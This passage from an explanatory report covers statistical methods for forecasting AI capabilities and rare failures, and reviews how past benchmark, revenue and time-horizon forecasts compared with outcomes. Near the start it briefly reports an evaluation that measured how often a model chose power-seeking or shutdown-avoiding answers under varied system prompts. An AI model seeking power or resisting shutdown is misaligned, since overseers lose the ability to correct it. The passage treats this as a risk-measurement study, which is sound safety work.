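| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test questions | 20 | 320 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its average error, a factor of 50, is still large. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, so the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

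The method did better when the probabilities were larger. In one test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average factor of 1.15. The error grew to a factor of 1.5 when no system prompt in the test set had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

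Underestimates and overestimates have different consequences, since an underestimate can persuade a developer that an unsafe model is safe. For the dangerous substances, the extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability in 34 percent of forecasts and the bell-curve method in 72 percent. Jones and colleagues note that both methods are biased, because an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. They publish single forecasts without ranges and leave uncertainty estimates to later work. Until then, a user can base a range on past errors. For example, roughly 70 percent of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

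Such a range holds only under conditions like those of the experiments. The forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 questions to 90,000, while companies answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but forecasting from 1,000 questions to a billion would extend it by six orders of magnitude. The experiments also concerned single answers. For an agent, a tester would have to estimate the chance of failure over a whole run, and hundreds of long runs per task take far more computation than hundreds of short answers.

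The test questions also have to resemble those in real use. In the experiments, both sets came from the same source, and nobody adapted their questions to the model's replies as a determined attacker would. Suppose 1 percent of real uses are of a kind missing from the tests, and the system fails in 10 percent of those uses. It would then fail 100 times in 100,000 uses. More test runs of the old kind would lower the calculated bound without revealing these failures, and an extreme-value curve fitted to the same tests would miss them too. Developers can reduce the problem by drawing test questions from earlier use or from a small trial release, although people may use a more capable model in new ways.

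## How to test whether forecast ranges are calibrated

The simplest way to test 90 percent ranges is to count how many contain the outcome. This test is weak when there are few forecasts. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the outcomes are independent, 7 or fewer of 10 ranges will contain the outcome about 7 percent of the time, and 15 or fewer of 20 will about 4 percent of the time.

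Real overconfidence is also easy to miss. Suppose an evaluator calls a forecaster overconfident if 15 or fewer of 20 outcomes fall within the forecaster's 90 percent ranges. A forecaster whose ranges actually cover only 75 percent of outcomes would still pass this test 41 percent of the time. To detect this overconfidence with 80 percent probability, at a similar risk of wrongly calling a calibrated forecaster overconfident, the evaluator needs about 40 independent outcomes.

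### Outcomes that share a cause

AI forecasts rarely have 40 independent outcomes. Suppose that in January someone gives ranges for the best scores on ten benchmarks at the end of the year. If one new model is much stronger than expected, most of the scores will exceed the ranges together. When any two hits have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* questions are worth roughly

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions count as 1.8.

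A perfect record is weak evidence of calibration when a common cause can make many ranges hit or miss together. For example, a forecaster might give ten ranges a year with a true coverage of 75 percent. If the outcomes were always independent, all ten ranges would hit in 6 percent of years. That would rise to 40 percent if a common cause made all ten hit or all ten miss in half of all years and the outcomes were independent in the rest.

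Outcomes can also depend on one another over time. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, explain that if ranges made one period ahead use all the available information correctly, each outcome has the same chance of falling inside its range, regardless of earlier hits and misses. Runs of misses therefore suggest that the forecaster overlooked something. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, found such runs in forecasts of daily bicycle rentals by three general-purpose forecasting models. The models' 80 percent ranges contained about 80 percent of outcomes overall, but less than 60 percent in some periods.

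This check needs care at longer lead times. Two year-ahead forecasts made a month apart are exposed to the same surprises for eleven months, so even an ideal forecaster's misses would come in runs.

### Where the outcome falls in the forecast

Counting hits ignores where in the range an outcome falls. The probability integral transform (PIT) records this position. If *F* is the forecast's cumulative distribution, which gives the probability of a result at or below any value, and *y* is the outcome, the PIT value is

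*u* = *F*(*y*)

Cotra's 80th percentile for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was about 40 hours. If the outcome is 40 hours, its probability integral transform (PIT) value is about 0.8.

For a calibrated forecaster, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many of them is flat. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes how to interpret other shapes. A U shape usually means that the ranges are too narrow, because too many outcomes fall in the extremes. A hump in the middle suggests that they are too wide. A slope suggests bias; for example, if AI progress keeps exceeding the forecasts, the values pile up near 1.

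With small samples, the histogram's shape can be due to chance. Thirty values sorted into ten bars average three per bar, but a calibrated forecaster could easily have none in one bar and six in another. Using three bars of about ten values each would be more stable but would show only large calibration errors.

A flat histogram does not show that a forecaster is good, even if it is based on thousands of outcomes. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre changed every time. An ideal forecaster knew each centre. A second ignored it and always gave the same distribution, with ranges 1.4 times as wide as the ideal forecaster's. A third picked at random each time from three faulty forecasts, one too high, one too low and one too wide. All three forecasters had nearly flat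 histograms, even the third, whose faults almost cancelled out over the whole set.

Sorting the forecasts into groups can expose errors that cancel out when all the forecasts are pooled. An evaluator could draw separate histograms for coding and mathematics benchmarks, or for the months after a major release and other months. Each group has fewer outcomes, so this works only with a long record of forecasts and outcomes.

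### Scores that reward honest ranges

Ranges can have the right coverage and still be useless, so evaluators use proper scoring rules. Under these rules, forecasters can't expect to score better by reporting something other than what they believe.

The pinball loss is a proper score for a single quantile. If the forecaster gives *r* as the quantile at level *q*, and the outcome is *y*, the loss is

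*q*(*y* − *r*) if *y* is at least *r*, and (1 − *q*)(*r* − *y*) if *y* is below *r*

Suppose a forecaster puts the 90th percentile of a time horizon at 16 hours, and the evaluator measures distances in doublings. The penalty is 0.9 if the outcome is 32 hours, one doubling above the forecast, and 0.1 if it is 8 hours, one doubling below.

With these unequal penalties, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe. A small increase in *r* raises the loss by 1 − *q* times the increase if the outcome falls below *r*, and lowers it by *q* times the increase if the outcome falls above. The two effects balance when the forecaster believes the outcome has probability *q* of falling below *r*. Moving *r* away from that point in either direction raises the expected loss.

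For a range from *l* to *u* that should miss with probability *α*, adding the pinball losses of both ends and multiplying by 2/*α* gives the interval score:

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end, if it is outside)

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that this score is proper. For a 90 percent range, *α* is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 20 to the score. The table shows the scores for two time horizon ranges, again measured in doublings. Lower scores are better.

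| 90 percent range | Width | Outcome 6 h | Outcome 12 h | Outcome 48 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 h | 2 | 2 | 13.7 | 53.7 |
| 1 to 32 h | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16.7 |

If the outcome is 12 hours, the narrow range misses it by log<sub>2</sub>(12/8), or 0.585 doublings. This adds a penalty of 11.7 to the range's width of 2, for a score of 13.7. The wide range contains the outcome and scores 5. But one outcome isn't enough to tell which forecaster is better, since the narrow range would score better if the outcome were 6 hours.

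Gneiting and Raftery's proof covers any increasing scale, so the evaluator may score in doublings rather than hours if the scale is fixed in advance. In hours, a few models with very long horizons would dominate the average. The range must also run between stated quantiles, here the 5th and 95th percentiles. If forecasters promise only 90 percent coverage and choose the ends freely, their ranges are difficult and perhaps impossible to compare, according to research cited in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022).

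Correct coverage and narrow ranges together don't guarantee a good score. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose uncertainty changed over time and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods.

| Method for 95 percent ranges | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles for each forecast | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same range every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
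| Smallest average width with correct coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The last method reduces the width of its ranges by giving a single point when uncertainty is highest, which is when a range is most needed. Those points miss the outcome, and the score penalises larger misses more heavily.

If forecasters give a full distribution, the evaluator can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible value, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below that value, subtracts 1 if this proves true and 0 if it doesn't, and squares the difference. It then adds up the results over all values:

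CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − **1**(*x* ≥ *y*)]² d*x*

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) explains that the CRPS uses every quantile, while the interval score uses only two.

For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, so forecasts with and without ranges can be scored on the same scale. Suppose one forecaster predicts a horizon of exactly 24 hours, and another gives a bell curve centered on 24 hours with a standard deviation of one doubling. Measured in doublings, the first scores 1 and the second 0.60 if the outcome is 12 hours. If it is 24 hours, the first scores 0 and the second 0.23.

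Average scores are comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions. Someone who forecasts next month's scores on a stable benchmark will get a better average than someone who forecasts new capabilities in three years, regardless of skill. For time horizons, the straight-line trend with its prediction interval is a useful baseline. Using a more complex model isn't justified until it beats that baseline on the same questions.

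Diebold and colleagues prove that no ranking of incorrect forecasts can suit every user. For example, a company planning a product may need an accurate median, while a safety team may care mainly about the upper tail.

### Testing by lead time

Forecasts with different lead times need separate tests because their errors can cancel when pooled. Suppose that 90 percent ranges cover 98 percent of outcomes a month ahead but only 82 percent a year ahead. With equal numbers of each, overall coverage is 90 percent, even though the forecaster is underconfident about the near future and overconfident about the distant one. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that the pooled calibration error can never be larger than the average error across lead times, so pooling can hide miscalibration but not create it.

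Outcomes can take years, so researchers also run rolling backtests. They choose a past date, give the forecasting method only the data available then, and record its ranges for several lead times. They then compare the ranges with what happened, move the date forward, and repeat.

A backtest should use only data that was available at the forecast date, which is a strict condition for time horizons. Years after GPT-2 and GPT-3 were released, METR wrote the short tasks used to estimate their horizons. It also enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and corrected its calculation that March. A backtest that starts in 2022 with today's figures therefore uses data that nobody had in 2022. It can still show whether a particular curve would have fitted, but not how well a forecaster would have done. The same problem arises when language models make the forecasts, because their training data may include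 the outcome. A fair test of them has to use outcomes from after the training data ends.

Information about past outcomes can also leak into the test through the choice of method. Suppose an analyst tries five methods whose 90 percent ranges each cover only 75 percent of outcomes, tests them on ten past outcomes, and publishes the best result. If the methods' misses were independent, there would be a 75 percent chance that at least one method's ranges covered nine or ten of the outcomes. Methods tested on the same outcomes tend to miss together, which lowers this chance, but the best of several results still tends to overstate coverage. Even an analyst who tries only one method may have picked it because the trend is already known to have been roughly exponential.

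To avoid this, an analyst can choose and adjust the method on early data, then test it once on later data. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* did this by fitting a correction to the earliest 20 percent of the forecasts and testing it on later ones. Calibration improved in 62 percent of the combinations of model and dataset but not in the rest, so a correction that works on past data may fail on later data.

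Nguyen and Fithian used left-out task families to test the success curve rather than forecasts of later models, so their test is not a backtest in this sense.

### Ranges built from past errors

Conformal methods use past errors to set the width of a range, without assuming a bell curve or any other shape. The simplest version collects the sizes of *n* past errors and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a range that should miss with probability *α*, it takes the error in position

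(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

and extends the new forecast by that amount in both directions. With 19 past errors and a 90 percent range, this is the 18th smallest. If that error was a factor of 2.5, a new forecast of 24 hours gets a range from 9.6 to 60 hours.

The method works because, if the new error resembles the 19 old ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It then has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest old error. A 90 percent range requires at least nine past errors, and with exactly nine, the largest sets the width. With eight, the formula would use the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so no finite range has the guarantee.

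The 90 percent is also an average over all the sets of past errors that could have occurred. With only nine past errors, there is a 13 percent chance that the forecaster's range covers less than 80 percent of new outcomes.

Past and future forecast errors are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. This condition fails when the trend speeds up, because new errors tend to be larger than those from the slower years and more likely to fall on one side. Errors also differ by lead time, so a range for a one-year forecast needs errors from past one-year forecasts. There have been only seven separate one-year periods since GPT-2's release in 2019, and a 90 percent range needs at least nine. Using overlapping periods would give more errors, but they would not be independent.

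Randahl and colleagues describe versions that give more weight to past cases closer to the new one, for instance in time. This helps if recent cases are a better guide than older ones, but it reduces the effective sample of errors.

### When the errors change

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability and changes the range after each outcome. If *α*<sub>*t*</sub> is the miss rate used to set the range at time *t*, and *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the next rate is

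*α*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *α*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γ*(*α* − *m*<sub>*t*</sub>)

A miss lowers the rate, which widens the next range, while a hit narrows it slightly. For 90 percent ranges, nine hits reverse the effect of one miss. Over a long enough series, the share of misses approaches the target of 10 percent even if the errors change.

This guarantee is of little use with a few dozen outcomes. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lade, J. and Kumar, 2026) used a step size *γ* of 0.005 in its experiments, starting with 50 past errors and keeping up to 200. At that step size, ten misses in a row would only widen a 90 percent range to a 94.5 percent one. A step size of 0.1 would react much faster, but a single miss would widen the 90 percent range to a 99 percent one, which needs at least 99 past errors.

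Adaptive ranges also handle biased forecasts poorly, because they widen around the old forecast without moving its centre. Lade and colleagues simulated a sudden shift in a series, after which an outdated model was wrong by about 4 units on average. The standard adaptive method restored coverage with ranges 8.67 units wide, whereas correctly centred ranges would have needed a width of only 3.43. Adding a running estimate of the bias reduced the width to 5.50, but on three real datasets the same correction worsened the interval score by 6 to 15 percent. When AI forecasts have been consistently too low, moving the centre upwards makes sense if the cause is a lasting change in the trend, but it will overshoot if the cause was a one-time jump.

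Cho and Matteson point out that some adaptive methods respond only to whether a range missed, not by how much, so a miss by a factor of 1.1 widens the next range as much as a miss by a factor of 10. Their method uses the size of the errors and kept coverage steadier over time in their tests, but it has to estimate how uncertainty changes, which again takes a long series.

Testing forecasts for a few dozen AI models gives only a rough estimate of calibration. If 27 of 30 independent ranges contain the outcome, the observed coverage is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 73 to 98 percent. If shared causes mean the 30 outcomes carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval runs from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. Splitting the outcomes by lead time leaves even less data for each estimate. A test this small can detect ranges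 that miss half the time, but it can't distinguish a true coverage of 80 percent from one of 90 percent.

### Outcomes that are not exact

Some outcomes are known only as a lower bound, and statisticians call these censored. For example, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A forecast range of 4 to 12 hours missed, but it is unknown whether a range of 10 to 40 hours did.

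Leaving out censored outcomes would favour forecasters who expect too little progress, because the strongest models are the ones that exceed what the test can measure. Suppose that 14 of 20 ranges contained the outcome, 2 missed it and 4 are undecided because of censoring. Dropping the undecided cases gives a coverage of 88 percent, which looks close to the 90 percent target. The true coverage could be from 70 to 90 percent, and the evaluator should report that range.

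The evaluator can still use a proper score for part of the forecast. The evaluator knows that the horizon exceeded 2, 8 and 15 hours, and can compare each of these facts with the probability the forecast gave it. Gneiting and Raftery show that a score built from such comparisons stays proper when the evaluator gives some thresholds more weight than others. The CRPS can therefore stop at 16 hours, provided that the evaluator sets this limit in advance and applies it to every model. But this score does not test the forecast beyond 16 hours, which may be the part that matters most for safety.

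Measurement error affects every horizon, including those that METR reports as a single number. Suppose a forecaster's 90 percent ranges for the true horizon extend a factor of two either way and are perfectly calibrated. If METR's estimates have a 95 percent margin of a factor of two, only 79 percent of them will fall inside those ranges. The forecaster would look overconfident only because of measurement error. The forecast question therefore has to specify whether it is about the true horizon or the number METR will publish.

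Revising a benchmark can change whether a forecast counts as correct. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when it used a larger task suite. A forecast range with an upper end of 180 minutes would have been a hit on the old suite and a miss on the new one. A clear forecasting question specifies the version of the test, the agent software and the date of the result. If the question leaves out the version, the evaluator can score the forecast under both and report how much the scores differ.

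Cancelling questions about abandoned benchmarks also biases the record. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Benchmark operators are most likely to retire a benchmark early when AI improves faster than expected, so the cancelled questions would include many on which cautious forecasters predicted too little progress.

### Questions decades away

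No forecast of when AGI will arrive can be checked against an actual arrival date yet, but each year without AGI provides some evidence about which forecasts to trust. Suppose one forecaster gave a 50 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and another gave 5 percent. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the second forecaster will have given that result a probability of 95 percent and the first 50 percent. An observer who had trusted both equally should then give the second a weight of about two-thirds. This update is modest, and the two forecasters may still disagree about every later decade.

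Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies adopted it as a target, which is partly why it held. A warning about AI could turn out wrong because people acted on it. In either case, comparing the forecast with the outcome doesn't show what would have happened without the forecast.

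One substitute for waiting until long-range forecasts resolve is to check the same forecaster's record on short-run questions. If a person's 90 percent ranges miss half the time at three months, there is little reason to trust their ranges at thirty years. A good short-run record is weaker evidence about long-range calibration than a bad one. Sarma and colleagues warn that calibration on clear, near-term questions may not carry over to vague, distant ones. The main source of error also changes, from the scatter of individual models over a few months to the shape of the trend over decades.

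Consistency checks don't require known outcomes. For example, a forecaster can't reasonably give AGI a higher chance by 2040 than by 2050. The combined answers in the AI Impacts surveys fail another such check because they give much later dates for occupations than for tasks. Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, since a forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2400 would also pass.

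Revisions offer another test before the outcome is known. If *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is a forecaster's probability that an event will happen by a fixed date, and the forecaster uses all the information available, then

E[*p*<sub>*t*+1</sub> given what is known at *t*] = *p*<sub>*t*</sub>

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. Over many questions, upward and downward revisions should therefore cancel out, and earlier revisions shouldn't predict later ones.

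The size of the revisions also helps test calibration. For a calibrated forecaster who starts at probability *p*, the squared changes, including the last jump to 0 or 1, add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Starting at 20 percent, that is 0.16. If a forecaster moves from 20 to 60 percent, back to 20 and up to 60 again, the squared changes already total 0.48, three times that average. This can happen by chance on one question, but if it happens on many, the forecaster is overreacting to news.

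Median dates need a different standard, because they should move later as time passes without AGI, even if nothing else changes. If AGI had a constant 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the median would always be about 14 years away, so each year without AGI would push it a year later. Medians that move earlier are therefore more surprising than medians that move later. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for AI that can do every task moved earlier twice, by about 18 years in all. Researchers may have been slow to recognise a trend, or progress may have been unexpectedly fast. Two revisions, based on different samples of researchers, can't show which explanation is right.

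## How past ranges compared with what happened

Few published AI forecasts can be used to check how well forecasters set their ranges. Most give only a median, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The longest record of ranges covers two language model benchmarks, MATH and MMLU.

### Four years of MATH and MMLU

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had released, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. In August 2021, the best model solved 6.9 percent of MATH.

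In June 2022, the best MATH score was 50.3 percent, compared with a median forecast of 12.7 percent. The best MMLU score was 67.5 percent, compared with a median forecast of 57.1 percent. Both scores were above the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. Results on the other two benchmarks, which tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to mislead the model, were inside the ranges. A calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of four independent ranges about 5 percent of the time. These four weren't fully independent, since both misses came from improvements in language models.

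Hypermind's median forecast for MATH was too low only because results from Minerva, the model that set the record, appeared on the day the forecasts resolved. If they had appeared a day later, the best score would still have been about 7 percent, and the same median of 12.7 percent would have been too high. But Hypermind's forecasters weren't the only ones surprised. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and Minerva's 50.3 percent was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

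Some forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own distributions for June 2023, and he scored them a year later. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6 percent was at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result of 86.4 percent was at his 66th. Most of the improvements he had listed in his reasoning happened, though he forgot that larger models would also be trained on more data. Hypermind's forecasters had a month more information than he did. Their range contained the MATH result, but the MMLU result was again far above their distribution. Steinhardt had publicly called their MMLU median of 72.5 percent too low, because combining two existing models' strengths would already give about 74.

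The crowd on the forecasting platform Metaculus overestimated AI performance on the MATH dataset. According to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from 70.7 to 79.5 percent, and the outcome fell just below it at 69.6 percent. Weeks later, GPT-4 reached 84.3 percent by writing and running code, but the question's rules excluded calculators. With looser rules and a slightly later date, the same forecast would have been too low.

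On a second Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), the crowd's final median for the best score by 2025 was 95.1 percent, and the outcome was 94.8. The question stayed open until the day it resolved, so the close match is weak evidence of how well anyone forecast the score three years ahead.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By the time of the accuracy report, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI outcomes. Superforecasters gave 9.3 percent to the result AI achieved on the MATH benchmark, 7.2 percent to the MMLU result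 and 20.1 percent to the result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Domain experts gave 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and domain experts 8.6 percent.

If each of these probabilities is the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, the MATH and MMLU results fell between the superforecasters' 90th and 95th percentiles. That is a poor result for the superforecasters, but the Metaculus crowd had thought it might be worse. In August 2023, it gave a 25 percent chance that MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50 percent chance that MMLU would.

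Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Across all the resolved questions, individual participants were no more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly better than the algorithm.

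### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest surveyed 421 people about AI progress in 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The medians were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They were too low for Cybench, a set of security puzzles, where the forecast was 62 percent and the outcome 82 percent, and for OSWorld, a test of computer use, where the forecast was 60 percent and the outcome 72.6 percent.

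The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was 88 percent, but the best score was 80.9 percent. A statistical forecast was also too high. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on 38 earlier models, then forecast that the best agents would score 87 percent by the start of 2026. A method that does well in a backtest can therefore still be wrong on a new benchmark.

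Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 for autonomy and 30 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of these probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three outcomes are too few to conclude much, however.

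The survey's largest miss was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she forecast about $17 billion, but that her forecasts for nearly all the benchmarks were too high. She points out that this reverses the common view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate real-world use.

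### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra forecast that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 60 percent range of 15 to 40 hours. The forecast doesn't resolve until December 31, but by early March she considered it much too low. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. Her new guess was that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

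This forecast's score may depend on how the horizon is measured. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for an early Claude Mythos Preview had passed the lower end of Cotra's range by May, but METR couldn't tell from its task suite whether any model had passed the upper end. In November, METR published new measurements, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks make an outcome above 16 hours easier to measure, but a horizon measured on the new tasks isn't quite what Cotra forecast in January. She had expected the tasks to change and chose not to adjust for it.

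Her ten other predictions for 2026 are easier to check. She gave five tasks an 80 percent chance of being within AI's ability by the end of the year, and five harder ones a 20 percent chance. She graded them in mid-August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Of the five likelier tasks, AI had clearly achieved two (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest IMO problem) and probably a third (a simple visual novel). Of the five harder tasks, AI had not achieved four, and the result for the fifth, a publishable mathematics paper, was ambiguous.

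A calibrated forecaster would expect about four successes in the first group and one in the second by December, so these counts are consistent with her probabilities. Cotra nevertheless judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. She also noted that she had chosen easily specified tasks, which tend to be easier for AI.

The LEAP panel's median forecasts for the longest 80 percent horizon at the end of 2026 ranged from 3 hours among the public to 3.5 hours among superforecasters. A model reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, exceeding the public's median with more than seven months left in the year. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, the panel forecast 14 percent and the result was 33 percent.

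The outcome used to judge a forecast can itself be uncertain. In February 2026, before METR had published its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, one forecaster predicted it from the model's scores on other benchmarks. The formula gave a very high value, but the forecaster distrusted it because developers choose which scores to publish, and guessed 8.7 hours instead. Followers polled online expected 7.9. METR first reported 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to nearly 98, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*. After METR corrected its calculation in March, the estimate was 12 hours and the interval 5.3 to 66. Both guesses lie inside both intervals, and with a common slope for all models the estimate would have been a little over 8 hours. The forecast was below METR's published number, but it is unclear whether it was below the true horizon.

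### The outcomes together

The table lists each of these forecasts that has an available date, prediction and outcome. "Cannot test" marks a forecast published without a range, since we can't use it to check how well ranges were calibrated.

| Forecast | Made | Median | Stated range | Outcome | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | Aug 2021 | 12.7% | 90% range | 50.3% | No, above |
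| MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | Aug 2021 | 57.1% | 90% range | 67.5% | No, above |
| Video recognition, June 2022 (Hypermind) | Aug 2021 | 73.0% | 90% range | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images, June 2022 (Hypermind) | Aug 2021 | 70.4% | 90% range | 66.6% | Yes |
| MATH, June 2023 (Hypermind) | Aug 2022 | – | Full distribution | 69.6% | Yes |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | mid-2022 | 72.5% | Full distribution | 86.4% | No, above |
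| MATH, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | July 2022 | – | Full distribution | 69.6% | Yes, 41st percentile |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | July 2022 | – | Full distribution | 86.4% | Yes, 66th percentile |
| MATH, June 2023 (Metaculus) | by June 2023 | 76.3% | 50%: 70.7 to 79.5% | 69.6% | No, below |
| MATH by 2025 (Metaculus) | up to Jan 2025 | 95.1% | 50%: 92.9 to 97.2% | 94.8% | Yes |
| IMO gold (XPT superforecasters) | 2022 | – | None; 2.3% chance by July 2025 | July 2025 | Cannot test |
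| RE-Bench, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | around Dec 2024 | 1.1 | None | 1.13 | Cannot test |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | around Dec 2024 | 88% | None | 80.9% | Cannot test |
| Cybench, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | around Dec 2024 | 62% | None | 82% | Cannot test |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | around Dec 2024 | 60% | None | 72.6% | Cannot test |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | around Dec 2024 | 40% | None | 40.7% | Cannot test |
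| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | around Dec 2024 | $16 billion | None | $30.4 billion | Cannot test |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem, 2025 (AI Digest) | around Dec 2024 | 2% | None | 0.6% | Cannot test |
| 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 8.7 h | None | 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | Cannot test |
| Longest 50% horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | Jan 2026 | 24 h | 60%: 15 to 40 h | At least 16 h by May | Open |

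Ten of the resolved forecasts have a range or a full distribution, and six of those contained the outcome. This 60 percent is not a useful coverage rate, because the ranges were given different probabilities of containing the outcome and several forecasts concern the same outcome.

### Level, speed and width

A forecast can miss because it starts from the wrong level, because it assumes the wrong speed of change, or because its range is too narrow for the errors its author should expect. For a quantity that grows by multiplication, the first two combine as

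outcome / median = (true start / assumed start) × (actual growth / forecast growth)

The revenue forecast contained both errors. AI Digest told respondents that the three companies had annualized revenue of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure was from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of the year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast therefore assumed growth by a factor of 3.4, while revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.75:

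30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

The outdated starting figure explains almost half of the error on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI suspects that the main cause was underestimated growth, since many respondents extrapolated two- or threefold growth per year. Even a respondent who tripled the updated figure would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

The gap between the trend in time horizons and the actual result can be divided in the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. At METR's doubling time of 212 days, the horizon would have reached about 3 hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. A doubling time of four months would have given about 7 hours. The faster doubling accounts for a factor of 2.3, and the remaining factor of 1.7 could be one model's scatter around the trend or a measurement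 error.

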